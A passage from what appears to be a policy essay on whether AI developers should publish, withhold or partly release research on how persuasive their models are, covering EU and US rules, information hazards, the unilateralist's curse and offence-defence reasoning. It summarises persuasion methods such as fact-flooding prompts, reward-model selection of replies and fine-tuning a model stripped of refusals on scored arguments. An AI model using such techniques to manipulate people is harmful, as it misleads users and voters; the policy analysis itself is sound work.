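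That last exception could be a weak point. A company can use it if the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks and has no known differences that would make it materially riskier. Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot properly measure manipulation, because manipulation succeeds only if a person's view changes. A quick benchmark might miss a difference like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o.

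The company sends its findings to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include all relevant results, explain how the company ran and scored the tests, and give at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company may redact only what national security law requires it to. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, though the AI Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to submit the full version.

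The public gets much less. A company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. After a model's release, the company must also give some outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow its disclosure procedure, the company cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk.

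*European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that following the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and make a company restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information.

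### What California and New York require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety rules and, with each new advanced model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first US law of its kind.

Persuasion is not among those risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or committing a serious crime without human supervision. The listed crimes include extortion and theft by false pretences. The definition might therefore cover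 an unsupervised chatbot that defrauded savers of two billion dollars, but it would not cover one that persuaded two million people not to vote.

New York's RAISE Act leaves the same gap. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the New York and California laws share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical transparency reports. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models (2026)*, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to publish a required report, and up to $3 million for later ones.

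| Rules | Do they reach persuasion? | What the regulator receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as harmful manipulation | All relevant results, the methods and samples from each test | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No, except perhaps through large-scale fraud or extortion | Summaries of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models | Safety rules and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |

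Both state laws let a company remove trade secrets or dangerous details from a published report, but as far as possible the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why. A similar rule for persuasion research would let readers tell a withheld result from a test that never took place.

### Telling the public and telling a regulator

Confidential reporting largely solves the problem of only the company knowing how persuasive its model is. The AI Office gets the results, the methods and some samples, while propagandists learn nothing. Confidential reporting is easier to defend than full publication because the case for it does not depend on whether attackers could run their own tests.

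Confidential reports allow less scrutiny than published ones. Officials can check a company's reported score against a handful of sample conversations, but they have limited time and staff. When the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter finished their work in 2025, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even a well-staffed office would lack the range of outside researchers who might notice a flaw or repeat the experiment in another country.

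The public also gains little ability to protect itself. The Commission can order a safeguard for a model sold in Europe, but an election official in Brazil, like journalists and legislators elsewhere, has only the published summary, if there is one. All of them need to know at least how large the effect is and how the company measured it. Researchers who want to repeat the test also need its exact wording, and publishing that carries the risk from careless or poorly resourced attackers.

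Another route is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess risks to elections and public debate, and to give vetted researchers access to data to study those risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues are unsure whether a judge would treat an AI's slanted editing as one of these risks. They also doubt that the EU will enforce the rules firmly against large American companies.

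### Whether a duty would discourage testing

A law that required companies to publish their findings on persuasion, but not to test for it, would reward those that don't test, because they would have nothing embarrassing to report. OpenAI's promise to publish tests for the risks it tracks has a similar weakness, because OpenAI chooses which risks to track and, for whatever reason, has removed persuasion from its list.

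The solution is to make testing compulsory too, as the EU Code does. A signatory must assess harmful manipulation even if its own framework doesn't track it, and the Code's demand for realistic effort makes it harder to pass off a token test as a real one. To solve the problem, California and New York would have to require companies both to test for persuasion and to include the results in their transparency reports.

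Companies would still have some reasons to avoid research even if testing were compulsory. A company might run only the required tests and abandon more ambitious work, such as a search for the most persuasive way to train a model. In Europe, evidence that a model can manipulate people harmfully might also help the Commission or a court show that someone had broken the ban in Article 5. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring publication only for a standard set of tests and letting companies report exploratory work in confidence. Confidential reporting would spare companies bad publicity, although regulators could still act on the results. The public would not see some of the most informative experiments, but companies would have less reason to stop running them.

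## The case for withholding

Supporters of withholding regard certain persuasion findings as information hazards. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb.

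### Four kinds of hazard in a persuasion finding

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what passes from one person to another, and four of his types fit persuasion research.

A **data hazard** comes from specific, detailed material, such as a file of arguments with a score for how far each one moved readers. Someone can train a model on such a file without understanding why any of the arguments worked.

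An **idea hazard** is an idea that can be dangerous even without technical detail, because a capable reader can work out the rest. For example, a good engineer could build a version of a persuasive system from the sentence "Let a second model choose the most persuasive of twelve draft replies." Bostrom adds that showing something is possible can encourage imitators. The news that a model small enough for a laptop can be made as persuasive as a commercial one might encourage them even if the method is withheld.

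An **attention hazard** comes from pointing out something that people could already have known. A propagandist could have tried all eight instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, but no longer needs to now that the ranking is published. The better defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

A **template hazard** is the risk of giving people an example to copy. Bostrom's main example is a bad role model, but he also mentions working processes that a rival could imitate. A step-by-step account of how a company recruits participants, scores conversations, trains on the scores and tests again would show a propaganda office how to organise the same work, even if the company left out every prompt.

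A company can't remove all the risk by keeping its materials private, because publishing only the size of an effect can still attract attention. Someone who takes all four hazards seriously may therefore want to withhold much more than prompts and data.

However, secrecy is hard to maintain, and clumsy attempts at it backfire. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An AI company that announced a persuasion technique too dangerous to publish would tell propagandists that there was something worth looking for. Secrecy works best when nobody suspects it, but then nobody can ask the company about what it is withholding.

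Bostrom thinks the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has dangers too, and he doesn't conclude that dangerous findings should generally stay secret. He also lists doing less of the research as an option. For example, a company could measure its ordinary model and never train a maximally persuasive one, which would leave less to leak. In Europe, however, this would be hard to reconcile with the Code of Practice's demand for realistic effort.

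### Minds cannot be patched

The habit of publishing weaknesses comes largely from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker, the maker writes a fix, and the researcher publishes. Several experts recommended this model to the news site Axios for other risky computer science research. It could mean holding back a harmful result until a countermeasure was ready to publish with it, according to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018). One interviewee accepted that such restraint would slow research, but said refusing it amounted to "saying scientific progress is more important than societal stability".

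Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security. Software makers can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to give up.

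If people change their minds when a chatbot offers facts, their willingness to respond to evidence is what makes them vulnerable to persuasion. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees it as good news that politeness, evidence and facts were what worked. He has a point, because a public that no argument could move would be worse off. But for the same reason, that vulnerability can't be patched. People who rightly respond to evidence still can't check every claim during a conversation, and some of the claims will be false.

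A technique that works on human reasoning also has more potential victims than a software flaw. A flaw in an email program threatens that program's users, who can switch to another, while the technique threatens nearly everyone, including the officials and journalists who are supposed to respond to it. Google DeepMind's results differed between countries, though, so a method tested on British adults may fail elsewhere.

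Warning people is also not enough. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that constant suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information too. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes how people can recognise AI-generated content without resisting it. This fits the failure of the AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested.

The argument that minds cannot be patched is strong for covert campaigns but much weaker for persuasion through a company's own chatbot, where defenders can change what reaches people. Showing people a chatbot's instructions and holding models to accurate information both worked in experiments. However, these measures only protect people on services whose operators adopt them, so they won't stop a propagandist who runs a downloaded model without them.

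There may also be limits to what any persuader can achieve. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy tricks that a stranger could use in a short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that put a hard limit on how far people can be persuaded. The essay treats long-term contact as the larger risk. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than leaflets do, and an AI companion could provide that kind of contact to millions. If so, findings about months-long relationships with chatbots would be more hazardous than anything learned from nine-minute conversations.

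### Training towards a published measure

Developers can use a measure of persuasiveness to train a more persuasive model. They often improve a model by having it produce several answers, scoring them and adjusting the model towards the higher scores. A computer can score arithmetic, but scoring persuasion requires finding out whether a person's opinion moved, which costs money. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. A government or a large company could afford that, but publishing scored data, or a program that predicts the scores, makes the process cheaper for everyone else.

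Researchers have already used Anthropic's public 2024 dataset to make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on the dataset, having already trained it to stop refusing requests for persuasive text. They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions from different versions of the model. The model's texts moved readers by 0.103 on the study's scale before the training on Anthropic's arguments and by 0.178 after it. A neutral text moved readers by 0.056. Relative to that baseline, the model's persuasive effect more than doubled, from 0.047 to 0.122, but remained modest.

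The researchers next used the scores to train the model to prefer arguments that had moved readers a lot over arguments for the same claim that had moved them less. This added almost nothing (0.185 against 0.178), so the improvement came from the persuasive texts rather than the scores. Dalmiere and colleagues caution that this does not prove the scores useless, since both rounds of training used the same dataset. Another reason for caution is that, unlike in most other studies, GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and personal details about the reader.

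Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse. Imitation barely helped, while their reward model helped a lot. The amount of data may explain the difference, since only three people judged each of Anthropic's arguments, while the Hackenburg team's reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations. If so, a large scored dataset is far more dangerous than a small one, and the conversation logs that Hackenburg and colleagues withheld for privacy were the most dangerous part of their work.

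In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers trained small models to persuade another language model by rewarding them when they succeeded. The small models improved, even against listener models they had not trained with, but remained less persuasive than the leading models. Success with simulated listeners may not carry over to people, but anyone can run this kind of training without recruiting human participants.

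A harmless subject does not make a dataset safe either. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that models trained on benign persuasive text tried to persuade more often in most categories, including plainly harmful ones. The study counted attempts, so it doesn't show whether the models succeeded. But it weakens the assumption that a model trained on essays about space ethics would learn only about space ethics.

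These concerns came up in an online forum discussion about *persuasion-prediction* (Finke, 2024), a program that predicts how persuasive a text is. Finke had released the code for anyone to reuse. One reader objected that any help with measuring persuasion directly advances a dangerous capability, and asked how the work would make anyone safer. The same reader acknowledged that without such tests, people might not notice that models were becoming more persuasive.

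Finke, a statistics student, felt conflicted. A program that predicts how persuasive a text is could protect people, for instance by warning them about a manipulative email and offering to rephrase it. But the same program could also choose the most persuasive of a thousand drafts. Finke suggested sharing any improvements on the published version only with safety organisations. Another participant agreed that precise measures were valuable but thought many were unsafe to publish.

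Other researchers have made a similar tool public. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) reports that the combined predictions of several language models were better than humans' judgments of arguments. The researchers released their data and code so that others could monitor what models can do. Finke's compromise would work only if everyone who built a better predictor kept it private.

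### Rhetoric, marketing and advocacy

An obvious objection to withholding these findings is that people have taught persuasion openly since Aristotle. Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human at persuading* mentions thousands of books, college classes and a self-help industry on the subject. If marketing students may learn which arguments work, it seems odd to withhold a chart showing which ones work for a chatbot.

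One reply is that machines change what people can do with old knowledge. A student needs years to become a good speaker, while a chatbot can follow a new instruction at once, in every conversation it holds. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that AI systems are now better than expert humans at persuasion by text, although people can match them when researchers put artificial limits on the AI. In *Persuasive communication systems*, Braca and Dondio (2023) set out to use Aristotle's means of persuasion in a machine-learning system, intended for targeted online advertising, that identifies which people respond to which style.

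The objection is still strong against withholding the size and mechanism of an effect. A book on rhetoric helps listeners recognise a trick as well as helping speakers use it, and publishing the finding that chatbots persuade by piling up claims could do the same. The objection is weak against withholding a large file of scored conversations, because few people would learn much from reading the file, but it could be used to train a model to persuade.

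Miller (2017), in *Ideological engineering and social control*, warned that governments could use AI to control what people believe. Someone who planned to study animal advocacy commented that nearly all research on changing minds carries a risk of misuse, because the industry that advocates oppose can read it too. The commenter answered that evidence-minded people would use the research most, and that a study of how to increase empathy would help animal advocates more than the industry, but called these explanations fragile.

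Advice such as "lead with facts" can serve any side, which weakens the case for publishing findings on AI persuasion. The accuracy rule that Costello and colleagues tested is an exception, because it favours honest persuaders. A company could reasonably publish results like that one while withholding techniques that work equally well for anybody.

### The unilateralist's curse

A finding stays private only if everyone who has it keeps it private. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this often fails even when everyone means well. Suppose five groups have made the same harmful discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that a given group holds back is 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So the chance that at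 least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If ten groups each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a harmful finding, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish it. This can happen even if no group is greedy or reckless, because the most optimistic group effectively decides for all of them. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

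The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI companies hire similar people who read the same papers, so their mistakes probably overlap, and the true figure would be between 10% and 41%. The model also assumes everyone acts for the common good. A real company might publish to impress investors or stay silent to avoid embarrassment.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing does no harm because someone else will publish soon anyway. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

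Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this, all of which AI companies could use.

- **Talk first.** Companies could privately share their evidence and reasoning before any of them publishes. This may settle the disagreement, but it also spreads the finding to competitors.
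- **Raise the bar.** A company that cannot consult the others could publish only if the benefit looked large. In the paper's worked example, a group deciding alone should act whenever it estimates a benefit above zero. With four groups, each should wait until its estimate is as large as the typical error in such estimates.
- **Defer to the group.** Companies could follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote and accept the result. If a vote is impossible, each could imagine one and do what the majority would probably choose. A company would remain free to think the others wrong, so long as it did not act on that view.

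Voting makes a big difference in the five-group example. The table shows the chance of each kind of mistake under three rules, assuming each group has an independent 10% chance of misjudging any finding, harmful or useful.

| Rule | A harmful finding gets out | A useful finding stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one group may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

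Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse of the curse, shown in the last row. When a project needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic member can stop it, just as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. A cautious AI company could not suppress a discovery that four others had also made and wanted to publish. But it could block a comparison that needed access to every company's unreleased models, or hide a finding about its own model that nobody else could make. A review panel that required unanimous agreement to publish would have the same problem.

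A further objection is that people who acted alone have sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler as examples, and argues that conformity is already strong enough. It says that anyone who wants a finding withheld should point to specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past mavericks may have done more good than harm overall, but note that successes are easier to remember than failures and that earlier societies may have been too deferential. One reader of the essay suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise.

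The unilateralist's curse matters more in some fields than in others. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) observes that society often catches individual mistakes. For example, a chemist can safely put forward a doubtful drug candidate because later trials will expose its side effects. Armstrong would worry most about rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three. Persuasion findings fit this description only in part. Europe has rules for them and opinions can shift back, but nobody can withdraw a training method once it is public.

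Even a well-run vote leaves open who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision affects, which for persuasion means the public. A vote among five AI companies would exclude the public, and if they voted for secrecy, all five could still use the finding in their own products. Bostrom warned of this danger in secrecy generally, writing in 2011 that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He also thought that scholars were too fond of their own fields to judge them fairly, and that if society restricted some research, outsiders should help choose which. For AI companies, that would mean giving regulators and independent researchers a say in what stays private and making a binding promise not to use withheld techniques on customers.

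## The case for publishing results but not methods

Supporters of partial release would tell everyone how large a persuasive effect is and why it occurs, but restrict whatever would let a stranger reproduce it. Voters and lawmakers would then learn enough to judge the risk, while a propagandist would have to repeat the expensive work. (Biologists have tried something similar with dangerous virus research, which a later section covers.)

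Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the people who gain most from a risky publication are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it themselves. A well-funded intelligence service may not need the paper, and an amateur can't do much with a bare description. Code, data and easy-to-use tools let more amateurs apply the finding, so leaving them out might limit how many people can use it, at least until someone else builds the tools.

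### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. It published its results and a small version of the model but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, to show that an attacker could easily do the same and that partial publication was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode doesn't show whether the delay gave people time to prepare or whether there was little to prepare for.

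A team at the University of Washington tried a different restriction with Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. The team published Grover's code, but for several months researchers had to email the team to get the larger versions. Then the team put those online for everyone.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and charities, issued voluntary recommendations on responsible publication. It asked researchers to describe possible harms in their papers, research leaders to review risks early, and conferences to review risky papers separately. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors for a statement on social impact in 2020 and made it part of a checklist in 2021. This makes authors think about misuse but leaves them to decide what to release.

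Toby Shevlane then developed the idea of structured access, in which a developer keeps a model on its own computers and lets people use it through a controlled service. The developer can limit what users do and cut off anyone who abuses the model. OpenAI had already offered GPT-3 this way in 2020, and this became the usual way for the largest companies to provide their best models, partly because it lets them charge for use. But other developers kept releasing models, including the Llama models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to persuade, for anyone to download.

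### Two papers from October 2026

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people the tricks that recur in false claims on any subject. They started with 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, about three quarters of which had been rated false. GPT-4o listed the persuasive tactics in each claim, and the researchers sorted these tactics into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Conspiracy theories appeared with invented information and appeals to fear more often than chance would predict.

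The team then tested this "playbook" on 749 American adults. One group read a briefing about the strategies, with a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. Other groups read part of the briefing, a question about accuracy, or nothing. Everyone rated 20 claims for believability on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each person's average rating for true claims with their average for false ones.

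The full briefing widened that gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was too little to distinguish from chance. On subjects people said were unfamiliar, it widened the gap by 0.42 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.80. Belief in true claims did not fall. The language model GPT-4o-mini improved by 1.29 points when given the same briefing. The playbook is therefore a promising but unproven defence for people. AI wrote all the false claims, so the playbook may work differently on human lies.

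Guo and colleagues also tested whether the playbook would help someone lie. They had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims, some with the playbook's guidance and some without, and had a language model rate their believability while playing 100 different people. The playbook raised the average rating from 2.68 to 2.94, but giving the simulated readers the full briefing more than cancelled that gain. The team considered it inappropriate to show participants so many deliberately persuasive falsehoods, so nobody knows how much the playbook would help someone deceive real people.

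Because of this risk, the researchers withhold the labelled claims, the strategy briefings, the prompts for generating false claims and the 2,000 claims themselves. Other researchers can ask for them. Once a journal accepts the paper, the team will publicly archive its aggregate results, anonymised participant data, analysis code and the 280 claims from its main experiments.

These restrictions protect less than they seem to. The paper defines all 48 strategies and shows how common each group is and which groups occur together, which is much of what the briefings teach. Someone could also rebuild a rough copy of the labelled claims, because the original claims are public and the team plans to release its GPT-4o labelling instructions. More awkwardly, the briefing is itself the defence, so the restrictions make a teacher ask for the tested version before using it in class, even though a propagandist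 can write a decent substitute from the charts.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* could separate its measurements from its tools more easily. Its researchers published articles about a concept they had made up, and eight of ten AI search services cited them within a week. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm put out 13 posts in under half an hour, and an hour later one service was citing one of them.

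They cite that purchase as evidence that manipulators can already buy such services, which is one of their reasons for publishing at all. They are withholding their templates and tools but say they may release aggregate measurements after a review. They also sent their findings to all ten services, which can change how they choose sources, and six acknowledged them. A team that discovers a way to persuade people has no comparable group to notify except the companies that run chatbots.

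### Sorting one study item by item

Persuasion researchers have often released far more than their results. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues posted online the raw data, code and persuasive messages from *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. The page for *DebateGPT*, from the digital trust centre C4DT at the Swiss university EPFL, offers the code and data from a study of GPT-4's persuasiveness in debates.

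The 2025 study of 707 political issues is a useful example of what a more selective release would involve. The table rates each part of the study by its likely value to an attacker, a defender and a replicator, meaning a researcher who wants to repeat or check the work. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Item | Status | Value to an attacker | Value to a defender | Value to a replicator |
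|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes and the explanation | Public | Low to moderate | High: shows which risks matter | High: the result to check |
| Wording of the prompts | Public | Moderate: ready to paste, but easy to imitate | Moderate: useful for testing safeguards | High |
| Issues and survey questions | Public | Low | Low | High |
| Analysis code and aggregated data | Public | Low | Moderate: helps expose errors | High |
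| Description of the training | Public | High for a group with engineers and money | Moderate: shows which data to guard | High |
| Conversation logs with opinion scores | Withheld for privacy | Very high | High: could help train detectors | High |
| Trained models | Not mentioned in the data statement | Very high: no training needed | Moderate: useful for testing safeguards | High |

The most alarming item is probably a prompt that tells the model to act as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and make up evidence. It is also one of the least useful to an attacker, because the invented evidence did not make the model more persuasive. A company that withheld whatever looked sinister would hide this prompt and might publish the dull file of conversations and scores.

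The hardest decision is whether to publish the description of the training. Hackenburg and colleagues explain how they cut each conversation into partial ones so that the reward model could learn to judge unfinished discussions. They also trained the model to predict the user's next reply and ratings of the conversation, which helped stop it from memorising its training examples. These details could save an imitator weeks of trial and error, but without them other researchers couldn't tell whether the reward model had learned something general about persuasion or had exploited a quirk of the experiment.

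The reward model is harder to share than the other trained models. The team made it by training GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so it runs on OpenAI's computers and the researchers have no file to give out. An imitator who used the same service would need to avoid OpenAI's attention. Using a downloadable model would remove that problem, but the result might be less accurate. The Llama models that the team trained to imitate persuasive conversations would be easy to copy, but that kind of training barely made them more persuasive.

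If the team found a reliable way to anonymise the logs, it would no longer have its stated reason for withholding them. The logs are among the most useful items for an attacker, and they could then become public without anyone having considered misuse. An AI company that adopted partial release would therefore need to assess privacy and misuse separately.

### When the explanation is the method

Partial release works only if people can learn why something works without learning how to do it, and in persuasion they often can't. "Give many relevant facts" explains the main result of the 2025 study, and it is also an instruction that anyone can type into a chatbot. PsyPost's headline, "AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts", gives most of the method even to people who never open the article. In the AI search study, the researchers withhold their templates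 but report that one article on a website the services often cite can have more influence than 20 articles on a website they rarely cite, so a manipulator can learn which websites to target first.

The 2025 study's results strengthen this objection. On open-source models, a one-sentence instruction to lead with facts helped about as much as a reward model that took tens of thousands of conversations to build. On commercial models, the instruction helped more.

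However, the gain from the reward model is probably an underestimate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the model chose only between replies written under the same instruction. It might have done better if it could choose between a factual reply, a story and a moral appeal at each turn. The one-sentence instruction may also stop working, since it brought no overall advantage when Chen and colleagues gave it to newer models. An attacker who has only that instruction can't tell whether it still works, while one with a good reward model can at least compare different approaches.

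Trained models and scored conversations also can't be conveyed in a sentence. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations. If each took nine minutes, the study's average, collecting them again would take about 8,400 hours of participants' time. At the $20 an hour that *Risks from AI persuasion* assumes, that comes to roughly $170,000, before the cost of surveys, computing and engineers. A government could easily pay this, but most lone enthusiasts and small campaign groups could not, and they are the people partial release is most likely to stop. A substitute, such as conversations with simulated people, might reduce the cost, though perhaps also the quality.

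A company should publish what a reader could reconstruct from a sentence and restrict access to what someone would have to pay to rebuild, such as large scored datasets and models trained on them. It should publish its explanation of the results even when this reveals part of the method, because the explanation would be difficult to keep secret and lawmakers need it to know which features of a chatbot to worry about. It should usually publish short prompts too, because an attacker can write similar ones in minutes, while a replicator needs the exact words.

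### What replicators lose

Even a well-placed restriction makes mistakes harder to find. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to count and check 466,769 factual claims, and compared its ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. The ratings agreed well, with correlations of 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. But outsiders can't draw another sample from the private logs to see whether the system made more mistakes on some topics than others, for example on immigration than on transport. They also can't use the logs to test whether people were persuaded by the facts or by how authoritative the messages sounded.

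The playbook study's average result for people was inconclusive, and Guo and colleagues suggest running a larger trial. Anyone who wants to do so with the same briefing must get it from them. If they refuse or don't answer, another team would have to write its own version, and a different result might then be due to the new wording.

A company could reduce these losses by publishing a substitute for what it withholds, such as scored conversations about an invented local dispute. Outsiders could use these to check the company's counting and statistics, though this would not prove that the results on real political issues were correct. The company would also need to take care when releasing such a dataset, since a harmless subject does not make it safe.

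### Who decides who sees the rest

Guo and colleagues vet requests themselves, considering the researcher's credentials, purpose and commitment to reducing the risk of misuse. This takes few resources, and nobody knows the material better. But some requests will come from people who suspect that the study is wrong, and its authors are poorly placed to judge those. Their statement also sets no deadline for a reply and provides no way to appeal.

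Credentials are an imperfect test of trustworthiness. The people who replicated GPT-2 were master's students, and a strict rule might have turned them away. A propaganda office could also recruit someone with a university post. Nor can vetting control what happens to a file after a company shares it. An honest researcher may store it carelessly or pass it to a colleague who never signed an agreement.

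An AI company that vets requests for its methods has more to lose from a critic than other vetters do. If it reports a low persuasion score, it could cite the danger of misuse and refuse to share its prompts with an academic who doubts the result. The company might sincerely fear misuse, or it might be protecting a trade secret or a weak experiment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators, rather than the platforms, decide which researchers qualify for access to platform data. A public body could similarly vet requests for persuasion research methods, using written criteria, answering by a deadline and reporting how many requests it refuses. AISI has the expertise to do this in Britain, though someone else should handle requests about its own studies.

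Structured access would let such a body rely less on trust. It could keep the conversation logs on its own computers, run analysis code that researchers send in, and return only totals, which would also protect participants' privacy. A reward model needs tighter limits, because a service that scores any text on request would also help a propagandist choose between drafts. The body could cap the number of texts it scores or report only the average score for a large group of texts. Researchers could still recount the claims and check the published effects, but they could not train a second reward model on the logs and keep a copy.

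## Whether published findings help attackers or defenders more

Much of the publication debate is about whether a persuasion finding helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe approach this question using the offence-defence balance, a concept from the study of war that describes how easy attacking is compared with defending. They consider only deliberate misuse, so a finding that mostly helps attackers might still be worth publishing for other reasons, such as holding companies to account.

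### How the framework works

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider counterfactual availability, which is how easily attackers could learn of a discovery without the publication, either by making it themselves or by hearing about it from other attackers. The easier this is, the less harm the publication does.

A published finding helps attackers only if they can understand and apply it. Some never read research, and others lack the money, data or engineers that the method requires. Much also depends on whether attackers can use knowledge about defenses to improve their attacks, as when a forger studies a detector to learn what it misses.

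A publication helps defenders if it contains an idea they would have missed or alerts them to a danger they had not noticed. They don't need the alert when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.

Defenders also need to be able to act on what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many people will look for a fix once they know about the problem, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to spread. Sometimes a fix is hard to spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The researcher said the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys. That would have meant changing the locks in every building by hand. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

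By contrast, companies can usually patch software flaws. Attackers can also find many of these flaws without help, so publishing them gives attackers less new information.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to favour attackers more often than software research does, partly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch. They also doubt that detection will solve the problem. When the developers of the fake-news model Grover used a detector to filter its articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples. Even an accurate detector can be impractical. Catching fake voices on the telephone, for example, would require monitoring ordinary calls and would sometimes flag a real person. They add that the defenders are often large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves, so they learn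 little from publication.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse makes security worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They argue from general features of AI rather than measurements. Researchers have since run persuasion experiments that bear on several of the factors.

### What each side would know anyway

On the attackers' side, counterfactual availability is high for short prompts and low for large reward models, which few attackers would build from scratch.

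A company that studies how its own chatbot persuades people can use the results to improve it without publishing them. Publication helps other defenders, such as rival companies, regulators and outside researchers, who usually can't test an unreleased model and would not have made the discovery independently. It may therefore do more for defence against AI persuasion than Shevlane and Dafoe suggest it does in AI research generally.

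Attackers and defenders can both use these findings easily, because some of the most useful ones are instructions in plain English. Findings that help one side can also help the other. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a published persuasion prompt to test a defence. They also found that people resist a chatbot once they know its aim, which gives propagandists a reason to hide that aim, although most would have done so already.

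### Warning the people a chatbot targets

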